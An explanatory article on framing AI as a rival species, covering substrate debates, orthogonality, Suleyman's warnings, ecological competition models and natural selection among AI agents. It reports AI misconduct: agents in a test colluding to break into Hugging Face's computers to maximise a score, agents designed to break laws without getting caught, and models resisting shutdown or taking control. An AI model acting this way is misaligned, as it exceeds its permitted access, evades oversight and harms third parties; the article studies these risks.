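# AI as a silicon-based rival to humanity, and whether AI systems would treat human survival as an obstacle

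## What does it mean to call AI a silicon-based rival?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do tasks people do by thinking, such as writing, planning and playing chess. These systems run on silicon chips, whereas every known living thing consists largely of carbon compounds. Because of this contrast, some writers picture AI as a new kind of being that will compete with humanity. For example, in a February 2024 radio essay for the University of Houston, Haleh Ardebili called AI a new "non-carbon-based species", noted that it needs no oxygen, food, water or sleep, and asked whether it would befriend, abandon or harm people. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has since warned of a "silicon species", as Euronews reported in *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026).

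Ardebili infers a thing's needs from what it is made of, and its intentions from those needs, in a few sentences. Each inference requires its own argument.

### Carbon, silicon and substrate

Life on Earth is called carbon-based because carbon serves as the skeleton of its very large molecules, such as DNA. Each carbon atom can form four stable bonds, with other carbon atoms as well as with hydrogen, oxygen or nitrogen, which lets it build these molecules. Carbon makes up roughly half the dry weight of living matter. Silicon also forms four bonds, so scientists have wondered whether life elsewhere could use it instead, though nobody has found a silicon-based organism. The chemistry is discouraging because the silicon counterparts of hydrocarbons catch fire in oxygen at fairly low temperatures, and silicon's double bonds are far less stable than carbon's.

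Calling AI "silicon-based" describes only where it runs at present. AI is a program together with the numbers the program works on, and it runs on chips made with silicon, a semiconductor whose conductivity engineers can control finely enough to make billions of tiny switches. AI is not a silicon-based life form, and the chips are not alive either, since they do not feed or grow and are made in factories rather than by other chips.

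The opposite mistake is called "carbon chauvinism". The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase in 1973 for the assumption that life on other planets must have carbon chemistry because life on Earth does. People now also use it to criticize two other views: that a machine cannot be intelligent or sentient because it is not biological, and that biological life has a higher moral value than an artificial mind could have. Someone can reject one of these views and keep another, for example by believing that a chip could run a brilliant strategist but that the strategist would feel nothing.

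A substrate is the physical material a mind or program runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips. Substrate independence is the idea that the same mind could run on more than one. Bostrom (2003) gave a standard statement of it in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, writing that mental states can arise on any of a broad class of physical substrates, provided the system carries out the right computations. His argument needed only a modest version, that copying the brain's computational processes in enough detail, down to individual synapses, would produce conscious experience. He took the thesis as given, though he acknowledged that it was "not entirely uncontroversial".

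Critics dispute that step. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, argues that the energy a mind requires counts against substrate independence, which it calls an undefended premise of the simulation argument. The philosopher Susan Schneider, writing in Nautilus in 2016, suggested that if carbon suits complex life better than silicon does, the same chemical differences might matter for consciousness. She also proposed a test. If surgeons one day replace damaged brain regions with silicon chips and patients then lose some part of their experience, that would be evidence that silicon cannot support consciousness.

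Whether silicon can support experience matters for how people ought to treat AI systems, but it has very little bearing on rivalry, because whether AI could outdo or endanger people depends on what the systems do. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that an AI need not be self-aware to threaten human existence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that people must accept that "intelligence isn't just biological". One can accept this without sharing his belief that present systems are conscious.

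### How the two substrates compare

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) also explains what the difference in substrate amounts to. Designers of digital computers wanted every machine to follow instructions exactly, so that one program would give the same result on any chip. This requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it allows software to be separated from hardware.

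A brain, by contrast, computes at low power with components that differ from one person to the next, and what it learns is fitted to those components. (*We Do Need to Talk!*, an account of Hinton's argument from ArtDog Istanbul, puts the brain's consumption at 30 watts, about that of a dim light bulb.) Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A digital model is "immortal" in the sense that anyone who has kept a record of its connection strengths can run it again on new machines. The term slightly overstates the case, since chips wear out and somebody has to keep the file and pay for the electricity, but no such file exists for a person's knowledge.

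The advantage Hinton stresses most is in learning. A neural network, the type of program behind today's chatbots, consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and the network learns by changing these weights. Many identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and share what they learn. Each copy works out how its own weights should change, and every copy then applies the average of these changes.

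Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies move to 0.51, and each has learned from data it never processed. Hinton says in *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a passage published by CEOInterviews, that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits.

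Brains cannot do this because no two have the same wiring, so the strength of a connection in a teacher's brain would be useless in a pupil's. The pupil has to observe what the teacher says and does and adjust until the results match, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. In his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol in June 2025, he said digital systems are millions of times better at sharing information, and gave this as one reason why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

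Averaging works only among copies of the same model, which matters when AI is called a "species". Two networks of different design are much like two brains, in that one can learn from the other only by imitating its output. So although a model can pool knowledge with its own copies, it doesn't follow that AI systems in general form one community of knowledge, still less one with a common purpose.

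Schneider puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 hertz (cycles per second) and that of a processor's transistors in the gigahertz range (billions of cycles per second), which is at least five million times faster. But a brain has an enormous number of slow parts working at once. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites one estimate of about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for the whole brain, scaled up from a well-understood piece of the retina, and another of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. It would take 100,000 processors, each doing a billion operations a second, to match the lowest of these figures, and 100 million to match the highest. The comparison is uncertain because the estimates differ by as much as a factor of a thousand.

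Silicon has the advantage in copying, in the speed of single components and in preserving what a system has learned, while the brain uses less energy. Hinton's comparison of the two substrates covers ability and energy use, and does not show that an AI system would want to take control. He treats that as a separate question. He writes that if a digital superintelligence ever *wanted* to take control, people probably could not stop it, and that the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to.

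### What the chip leaves open

The same chip can run very different programs. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game of chess against Garry Kasparov, although many experts had believed that chess at that level required humanlike intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines, described Deep Blue to Stone as a "brute force search machine". It compared only possible chess moves, so it could not choose to stop someone from switching it off.

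An operator could replace a chess program on a server with an agent without changing the silicon. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on how well it predicts they will serve its goals. This one might plan over weeks, send messages and spend money.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that an intelligent alien that evolved might well care about food, injury and offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake. He imagines an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. On this view, living things compete because of their evolutionary history, and being made of carbon has little to do with it. Calling AI a species implies that it shares this history without showing that it does. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested to Stone that people who expect AI to turn on humanity are attributing to it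 the values of startup founders, with their "growth-at-all-costs" approach to competition.

Bostrom generalises the point in his orthogonality thesis, the claim that a high level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final one. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people do it to stay out of trouble and get on with what they care about, such as spending an evening with their children.

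The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. It allows for a superintelligence that values human welfare and for one that values only the digits of pi. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that the pi-calculating kind would probably be easier to build, but that is less obvious now that developers train large models on huge quantities of human writing.

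A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. For example, a company might want a video app to show people what they will enjoy, but train it to maximise minutes watched and end up with an app that keeps them awake until two in the morning. The app has no malice and may be very good at what it does. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Chess programs on ordinary phones already beat every grandmaster, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, business, persuasion and strategy as well.

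The substrate does affect which instrumental goals would be useful to an agent, though it does not determine the agent's final goals. An agent that can copy itself has less reason to protect any one machine, and Bostrom suggests that keeping the same goals may matter more to such agents than keeping the same body. An AI also needs electricity and chips, where a person needs food and air.

### Three claims in one phrase

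"Silicon-based rival" runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

1. *The material claim*: AI consists of different stuff from people.
2. *The opposed-interests claim*: AI has interests that conflict with those of people.
3. *The cost claim*: human survival is a cost to AI, in that an AI could achieve more of its goal if people were gone.

AI is made of different material from humans, but that proves almost nothing about whether the two will come into conflict. Humans have fought most of their wars against other humans, who share their chemistry. If anything, Ardebili's list of things AI can do without shows what AI has no direct need to compete for.

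Whether an AI's interests conflict with those of humans depends on its goals and its situation. Their interests can conflict without human survival being an obstacle to the AI. A landlord and a tenant have opposed interests over the rent, but the landlord would be worse off if the tenant died and the flat stood empty.

The cost claim does not require hostility. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI is not hostile to anyone, but it would have a reason to remove people if it came to expect more digits from a world without them than from continued cooperation with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a rush to superintelligence would end in ruin, take care to separate their case from tribal feeling. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they deny that they are writing an "AIs bad,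 humans good" tract. Even where the cost claim holds, an AI may lose too little from human survival for the loss to be worth acting on.

A constraint here is a condition that limits what an agent can do to pursue its goal, in this case the condition that people stay alive. People could constrain an AI in three ways.

People occupy land and consume energy and materials that an AI could use for its own goal, and it could also use the matter in their bodies.

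People can interfere. They might switch an AI off, retrain it to have other goals, or block a plan halfway through.

People can build new AIs with different goals. Such an AI could contest everything an existing AI has, and might be a much stronger opponent than the people who built it.

Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as resources and safety (the thesis of instrumental convergence). He mentions resources and interference together in a single footnote, where he is more certain about resources: human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." His caution about threats makes sense, because how far people can threaten an AI depends on how powerful it already is. People can constrain an AI by using resources, interfering with it or building a competitor, and the same people need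 not do all three. For example, a remote farming village takes up land but cannot switch off a data centre, while a laboratory of fifty people uses very few resources but could build a competitor.

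## Who describes AI as a rival form of intelligence, and what do they conclude?

The idea of machines as rivals is older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler headed "Darwin among the Machines". Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer who later became a novelist, had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. He proposed that machines formed a kingdom of life like plants and animals, and pointed out that the pocket watch had descended from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century. He concluded that people were already building the creatures that would succeed them as rulers of the earth.

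Butler anticipated the objection that steam engines cannot reproduce, and replied that for the time being people did it for them. Machines also needed people to feed and repair them, so he expected them to treat people roughly as people treat their domestic animals. He even thought humanity might be better off domesticated than wild. Yet the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant, and he later put the same ideas into a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has got rid of its machines. His argument that machines would treat people well depends on their needing human labour, and he gave no reason to expect the same of machines that did not need it.

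Alan Turing, whose mathematical work helped to found computer science, took up the idea in a talk in Manchester in about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He asked his audience to suppose that thinking machines were possible. Such machines would not die, he said, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip people. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, and referred to *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, he said that people might keep machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought that the species ought to feel humbled even then. Turing gave a reason to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but he did not explain why an able machine would want control.

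The contrast between silicon and carbon entered the argument after the first commercial silicon transistors went on sale in 1954. Neither Butler nor Turing made that contrast.

### Machines as heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years and argued that people should regard them as their children. He reasoned that much of what people now pass on to the next generation is culture (languages, sciences, skills) rather than genes, and that machines could carry culture further than human bodies can.

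He found a precedent in the work of the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first living things were clay crystals. In this account, carbon compounds were at first useful to the crystals and later took over heredity entirely. There is little direct evidence for the hypothesis, but clay consists largely of silicon, aluminium and oxygen, so if it is correct, carbon-based life has already replaced silicon-based life once, the reverse of a takeover by AI.

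Moravec expected people to enjoy the machines' labour for a while and then, like aged parents, to "silently fade away". For anyone who objected, he described an alternative in which a robot surgeon would copy their brain into a computer, layer by layer. This would help only if the same mind can run on a different substrate, which critics of substrate independence deny. The comparison with parents also has a weakness, because parents die whether or not they have children, but humanity doesn't have to disappear as its machines advance. Nor is the comparison very reassuring if the machines are what ends humanity.

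Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons to expect AI to succeed humanity in a 2025 interview. He argued that humanity has no single authority that could decide to prevent it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will in time gain resources and power. People can then choose, he said, whether to see their successors as offspring or as strangers. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that succession will happen, not whether people should welcome it.

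Arena's *The Silicon Man*, the last essay in an anthology on silicon, offers a reason to be glad about superintelligence by suggesting that building it could be the meaning of human life. A finch's curved beak has a purpose, cracking nuts, although nobody designed it, and humanity might have a purpose in the same sense: "man evolved to mine the silicon". The essayist acknowledges that a purpose alone is not enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food, which would explain why they exist without giving them anything to be proud of. The essayist argues that superintelligence would be different because its effects would be cosmic in scale, developers train AI on everything people have written, from textbooks to stray tweets, and greater minds might find whatever meaning the universe has.

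The finch example does not support this. Curved beaks spread because birds with them cracked more nuts and left more young. No human ancestor left more children by building a superintelligence, and natural selection cannot favour a trait because of something that will happen a million years later. The essayist also hopes the successors would do something worthwhile, but admits that indifferent AIs might destroy human projects, and probably humans, much as people raze ant colonies to build houses. The essayist calls building them a bet, and anyone who accepts it risks other people's lives as well as their own.

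Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who worked on hardware for artificial brains, expected a war over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he calls these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", and describes them as godlike. He counted himself, uneasily, among the Cosmists, his name for people who want to build artilects and see this as the next step in evolution. Their opponents, the Terrans, will not accept any risk that an artilect might come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes. The Terrans could not win against a finished artilect, so they have to strike before one exists. De Garis extrapolated from the rising death tolls of past wars and thought this one would kill billions.

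The war he forecasts would be between two groups of people. It would begin before the machines had done anything, so it isn't evidence of what an AI would want. The forecast depends on his guess about how many people would care enough to fight.

### Musk, Page and the boot loader

In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, and then has no further role. Arena's essayist quotes this post and another from April 2025, in which Musk wrote that humanity increasingly appears to be just that. The wording of both public posts is easy to check, but the essayist's reading of the second, that Musk had given up, is a guess.

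Arena also describes a 2012 meeting at which Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, told Musk that Mars would be no refuge because a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. The essay dates OpenAI's founding to 2014, a year too early, so its other dates may also be wrong. Musk is difficult to classify because he has warned for more than a decade that AI could replace humans, but has also founded a company to build advanced AI and another, Neuralink, to connect brains to computers.

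The best-known argument on the subject was between Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue at a party in California's Napa Valley, described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being a "specieist" who looked down on life forms for being made of silicon. Walter Isaacson tells much the same story in his 2023 biography of Musk. He dates it to a birthday party in 2013, while The New York Times, in December 2023, dated it to one in July 2015. There may have been one argument or several. The accounts agree on the insult and on the two positions, but Isaacson worked closely with Musk. Page does not appear to have published his own version, so his view is known mainly through people who disagreed with it or heard him argue for it.

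The charge of speciesism against Musk deserves an answer, whoever made it. The term comes from the debate over animals, where it means giving less weight to a creature's interests merely because of its species. Musk would be guilty of it towards a machine only if he discounted interests the machine actually has, and a system that feels nothing may have none. Giving a machine's interests equal weight also would not commit him to the view that humanity should make way for it, just as someone can believe that a gorilla's pain matters as much as a person's without believing that humanity should make way for gorillas.

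Musk repeated the boot-loader comparison at the 2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where he shared a stage with Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma. He said silicon circuits could not have evolved by themselves, so biology had to come first. Ma was unworried and thought people would always be wiser than the computers they had invented. Chinese has terms for both carbon-based life (*tanji shengming*) and silicon-based life (*guiji shengming*). In a much-repeated Chinese version of Musk's remark, humanity is the small piece of code that brings about silicon-based *life*, where Musk had said "digital superintelligence". This changes a comparison with software into a much stronger claim about two kinds of living thing.

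### Suleyman's case for keeping AI a tool

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft uses the language of species to argue that nobody should create a new one. He was already moving towards this position in August 2025, when his essay on AI that merely seems conscious urged developers to build systems that do not claim to have feelings such as shame, jealousy or a "desire to compete" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). By June 2026 he was calling speculation about consciousness in Anthropic's training documents "really, really dangerous", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models compete with Microsoft's own.

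He gave his "silicon species" warning in a BBC radio interview on 17 September 2026. According to NDTV Profit, he cautioned companies against building systems that can set their own objectives, earn money and own assets, because such machines would compete with people for resources regardless of how much they claimed to value humanity.

Suleyman has a point about the combination. Suppose an AI runs a trading business, keeps the profits and spends them on computing power so that it can trade more. Every megawatt it buys is one that a hospital or a bakery cannot use, even if the AI has nothing against either. An AI that only claimed to value people would keep buying, while one that really did value them would count the bakery's loss as a loss by its own standards and might stop. Suleyman is still right that caring does not abolish competition, because two charities with the same good intentions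 can bid for the same building. But caring could limit the damage considerably, and an AI can compete for electricity without wanting people gone.

Suleyman's second argument, which he had published the day before in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026), is about training. He attacks the constitution that Anthropic issued in January 2026 and uses in training, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Suleyman thinks that a model that learns this may come to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people would then have made a "synthetic species" they could not control. He raises three objections.

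The first is that the reasoning is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a text that describes its moral status as uncertain, Claude expresses uncertainty about its moral status, and people take this as a hint that Claude may be conscious. Suleyman is surely right that a model's words are poor evidence when its makers have trained it to produce them. The same is true of a model trained to deny having feelings. He seems to accept this, since Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* quotes him as writing that there is "no neutral self-expression of what an AI system is". If so, a model's denials cannot support his confident statement that AIs are not conscious.

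Suleyman also objects to anthropomorphism, or treating things as if they were human. The constitution encourages Claude to be curious about its own existence and to keep a clear sense of what it values. Suleyman expects this to make Claude look as if it has a self with desires, whether or not it has one. As an example of where this leads, he cites Anthropic's treatment of an older model, Claude Opus 3. After retiring the model, the company interviewed it about its preferences and gave it a blog in response to its request to keep sharing its reflections, as Anthropic announced in February 2026.

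His remaining objection is that consciousness is probably biological. He argues that living things have to keep themselves stable and alive, that feelings may have evolved to help them do it, and that a language model has no such drive. This is relevant to whether Claude can suffer, but it gives little reassurance about competition with humans, because an agent with no natural urge to survive may still need to keep running to finish a task.

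Suleyman illustrates the danger with an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test, told to get the highest score they could, coordinated with one another and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI company. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed someone was violating their rights. But by his own account, the agents did this with only a score to maximise, so the incident supports his warning about autonomy much better than his warning about welfare.

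Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* reports that Suleyman wants companies to keep speculation about a model's inner life out of its training and publish it separately for public review. He also asks for more openness about training and for independent checks on how models behave. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in the same week, and he wrote in an essay about it that the company would "happily trade some autonomy for control". According to CNA's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*, he told Reuters that teaching Claude it might deserve welfare would make the model much harder to turn off, though he credited Anthropic with good intentions.

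Anthropic did not immediately respond to the BBC, and Metz (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike* that it did not respond to the New York Times either. Its position must therefore be drawn from its earlier publications. In *Exploring model welfare* (2025), Anthropic called the possible consciousness of its models an open question and said it was time to address it now that models can plan, communicate and pursue goals. In its constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, the control Suleyman fears losing.

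In Metz's article, Arya Jakkli, a researcher who has studied this kind of training with the AI safety organisation MATS, comes closest to giving a reply. He agreed that Anthropic's approach could push a model towards dangerous behaviour, but said that telling a model it is *not* conscious is also risky, because models often misbehave when someone pushes them towards an extreme view. In his account, Anthropic takes a middle course by telling Claude to reason about the question for itself. Researchers could test which risk is greater by training copies of one model on different versions of the text and checking whether any of them resists being switched off more than the others.

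### Partners

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the research that led to the internet, predicted a partnership between people and computers. He compared them to the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. People would set the goals and ask the questions, while computers did the routine work. Licklider was willing to concede that machines might eventually do the thinking alone, and guessed that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred.

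In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help to regulate the Earth's climate, predicted electronic beings that think thousands of times faster than people and regard them much as people regard plants. He argued that these beings would want to preserve organic life because they too would need a cool planet, and organic life keeps it cool. This is a reason to keep forests and plankton, but less clearly a reason to keep people, who have been warming the planet. A sufficiently advanced AI might also find another way to cool its machinery.

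William Haseltine, a biologist known for his research on HIV and the human genome, is more cautious. In *A New Form Of Life*, published in the magazine Noema in September 2026, he calls AI a form of life but does not conclude that it must be an enemy. He considers outcomes ranging from human extinction to partnership. He belongs only partly with this group, because he considers partnership possible but doesn't predict it.

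### Where they disagree

If the reports are accurate, Musk and Page both thought digital minds could outgrow human ones, but they disagreed about whether that would be a loss. Page cared whether intelligence continued and spread, while Musk cared whether humanity did. No test of an AI system's abilities could settle this disagreement, because it is about values. Moravec and de Garis's Terrans disagree about the same thing.

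Suleyman and Arena's essayist disagree about whether people have a choice. Suleyman calls controlling a superintelligence an immense challenge but writes as though companies can still decide what to build. The essayist thinks there is probably nothing anyone can do, because a superintelligence will by definition act in ways people cannot conceive of. But people who could not foresee a superintelligence's actions might still have shaped its goals beforehand. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can predict the result, because the beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win. People may not know how to shape a superintelligence's goals, though, and Musk's warnings make sense only if they might fail.

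Hopes for partnership depend on AI continuing to need people, or valuing them without needing them. Licklider relied on the first condition, as Butler had a century earlier. Machines still need people, because people build and repair the factories that make the chips. By Butler's reasoning, the time to worry is when machines can run those factories themselves.

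## Could competition displace people without any AI intending it?

One species can wipe out another without attacking it. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause published experiments in which he grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same vessel on the same food. Neither eats the other, but one multiplied faster and the other died out. Under the principle ecologists call competitive exclusion, two populations limited by exactly the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely.

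If AI were a rival species in the ecologist's sense, people could die out as the losing *Paramecium* did, even if no AI intended it. The outcome would depend on how much each population takes from the other, which ecologists have a standard way of calculating.

### The two-population model

The model is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it separately in the 1920s and 1930s. Let H be the number of people and M the number of machines, each running a fixed amount of AI.

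dH/dt = r<sub>H</sub> H [1 − (H + aM) / K<sub>H</sub>]

dM/dt = r<sub>M</sub> M [1 − (M + bH) / K<sub>M</sub>]

The left-hand sides, dH/dt and dM/dt, are the rates at which the numbers of people and machines change. The growth rates r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>M</sub> describe how fast each population would grow if it were small and had plenty of everything. The carrying capacities K<sub>H</sub> and K<sub>M</sub> are the largest populations of people and machines that the environment could support if the other were absent. The coefficient a measures the effect of each machine on people. If a is 0.5, each machine uses up half as much of what people need as one more person would. The coefficient b measures the effect of each person on machines.

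The term in square brackets is the share of room left. When H + aM reaches K<sub>H</sub>, no room is left for more people, and above that the human population falls.

If both carrying capacities are 100 and each population's effect on the other is 0.5, each population stops changing when its own number plus half the other's equals 100. Both settle at about 67, a third below what each would reach alone, so neither disappears.

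If a rises to 1.5 and b stays at 0.5, the number of machines grows towards 100, where they take up the room of 150 people in an environment that can support only 100. The number of people falls to zero. The growth rates affect only how long this takes.

The human population can fall sharply before that point. When a is 0.9, about 18 people survive alongside 91 machines. Machines that compete weakly can also eliminate people if they become numerous enough. If a is only 0.5 but a new source of energy raises the machines' carrying capacity to 250, they would use up the room of 125 people, and again nobody would be left.

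The chemist Ugo Bardi draws a hopeful conclusion from Gause's principle in *The Limits to AIs*, a blog post he wrote with the AI model Claude. He thinks people and AIs will compete for land only temporarily, because AIs will find much better energy in space and may leave most of the Earth to people. That would help if the machines moved to space too, but using energy from space to run more machines on Earth would make the crowding worse.

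### AI's dependence on human industry

The model leaves out a lot. Machines multiply only because companies build them, and companies could stop. People do not keep multiplying until they run out of food, and birth rates have fallen in many countries as incomes rose. Competition from AI would therefore probably cause poverty well before it reduced the population.

The model's most serious omission is AI's dependence on human industry. People mine the copper, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail, yet in the model machines do better the fewer people there are. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. If everyone vanished, most data centres would stop within days, once the grid had failed and their generators had run out of diesel.

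The outcome changes if upkeep is the only limit on the number of machines and one person can look after one machine. With a still at 1.5, the value at which people died out before, both populations now settle at 40, because 40 + 1.5 × 40 = 100. Machines that crowd people out lose the people who maintain them, so the human population stops falling.

The protection weakens as machines need fewer people. If one person can look after ten machines, the numbers settle at about 6 people and 62 machines. If one person can look after a hundred machines, less than one person in the original hundred remains. Dependence also protects some people more than others, because AI needs the engineers at ASML much more than it needs a pensioner in Lisbon.

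### What people and AI both need

The size of a depends on how far the needs of people and machines overlap.

| Resource | What people need it for | What AI needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Farming, heating, transport | Computing and cooling |
| Land | Farms and homes | Data centres, power plants, mines |
| Water | Drinking and irrigation | Cooling, chip-making |
| Capital | Houses, hospitals, roads | Data centres, chip factories |
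| Food, oxygen, a mild climate | Staying alive | No direct need |
| Advanced chips | Useful, but people lived without them | Running at all |

Two species can share two resources if each runs short of a different one first. Two kinds of plankton can live in the same lake, for example, if nitrogen limits one and phosphorus the other. At present, hungry people are short of food, while AI companies are short of chips and electricity, which keeps competition between them weak.

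AI does not itself need oxygen or topsoil, so an economy run mainly for machines might let both deteriorate, much as factory owners have polluted rivers that other people drank from.

The overlap between what AI and people need is easiest to measure in electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. In 2025 it projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, just under 3%. AI accounts for only part of this, since data centres also store photographs and process payments. The share is much higher in some places, such as Ireland, where data centres took about 22% of metered electricity in 2024. Even there, other users are more likely to face higher bills or a long wait for a grid connection than hunger. Companies can also build more power stations, while the supply of land is nearly fixed.

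### Natural selection among AIs

The two-population model treats all machines as alike. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, argues that the differences among them would make matters worse. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, he concludes, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

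"Selfish" here describes what an AI does, whatever it intends. Selfish behaviour spreads an agent's own information, such as its genes or its code, often at the expense of others. A lion that kills another male's cubs can father more of his own, though he knows nothing about genes. Hendrycks says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in the same sense.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection could act on AIs, using three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI agents could easily meet all three. Companies will want different agents for different jobs, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers adopt some products more than others. The conditions don't require DNA, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers.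 Google's Chrome spread so successfully that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built a new browser on the technology behind Chrome.

To argue separately that selfish agents would win, Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent not to break the law and a less scrupulous one telling its agent not to get *caught* breaking the law. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus some profitable illegal ones. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent will tend to last longer if a firm's daily work depends on it, because the firm cannot easily switch it off. An agent that only seems useful may also sell as well as one that is useful.

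Agents that follow the looser rule about the law need only a small advantage to become the majority. Suppose they start as one agent in a hundred, and companies copy them 10% more often than strict agents in each round. The ratio of loose agents to strict ones then grows by 10% per round, and the loose ones are in the majority after 49 rounds. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so rounds could be very short.

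He thinks people would do badly in the same contest. A person takes nine months to produce and about twenty years to raise and educate, far longer than an AI needs to copy itself. He treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs, because whenever a firm replaces an employee with an AI, the AI spreads and a human role disappears.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but its successors learned to play for themselves, and language models have acquired abilities that their makers did not foresee. These examples are good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that competition selects for selfish systems, because a system can be hard to understand without doing anything to spread itself.

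### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked them. Breeders select for whatever traits they want, whereas blind selection tends to favour selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks shows that selection will occur in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusions follow only if that selection is blind.

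Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to train, copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not give rise to GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have also bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

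One objection is that competition will push companies to breed dangerous AIs, whether they mean to or not. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite commercial competition. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and a security failure in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But unsafe aircraft endanger the airline's own customers, whereas a company whose AI quietly evades a pollution law profits while the pollution harms other people, so competition encourages the evasion unless authorities catch it. Boudry and Friederich say safety depends partly on regulation and liability, and they concede that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and even its makers do not fully understand it.

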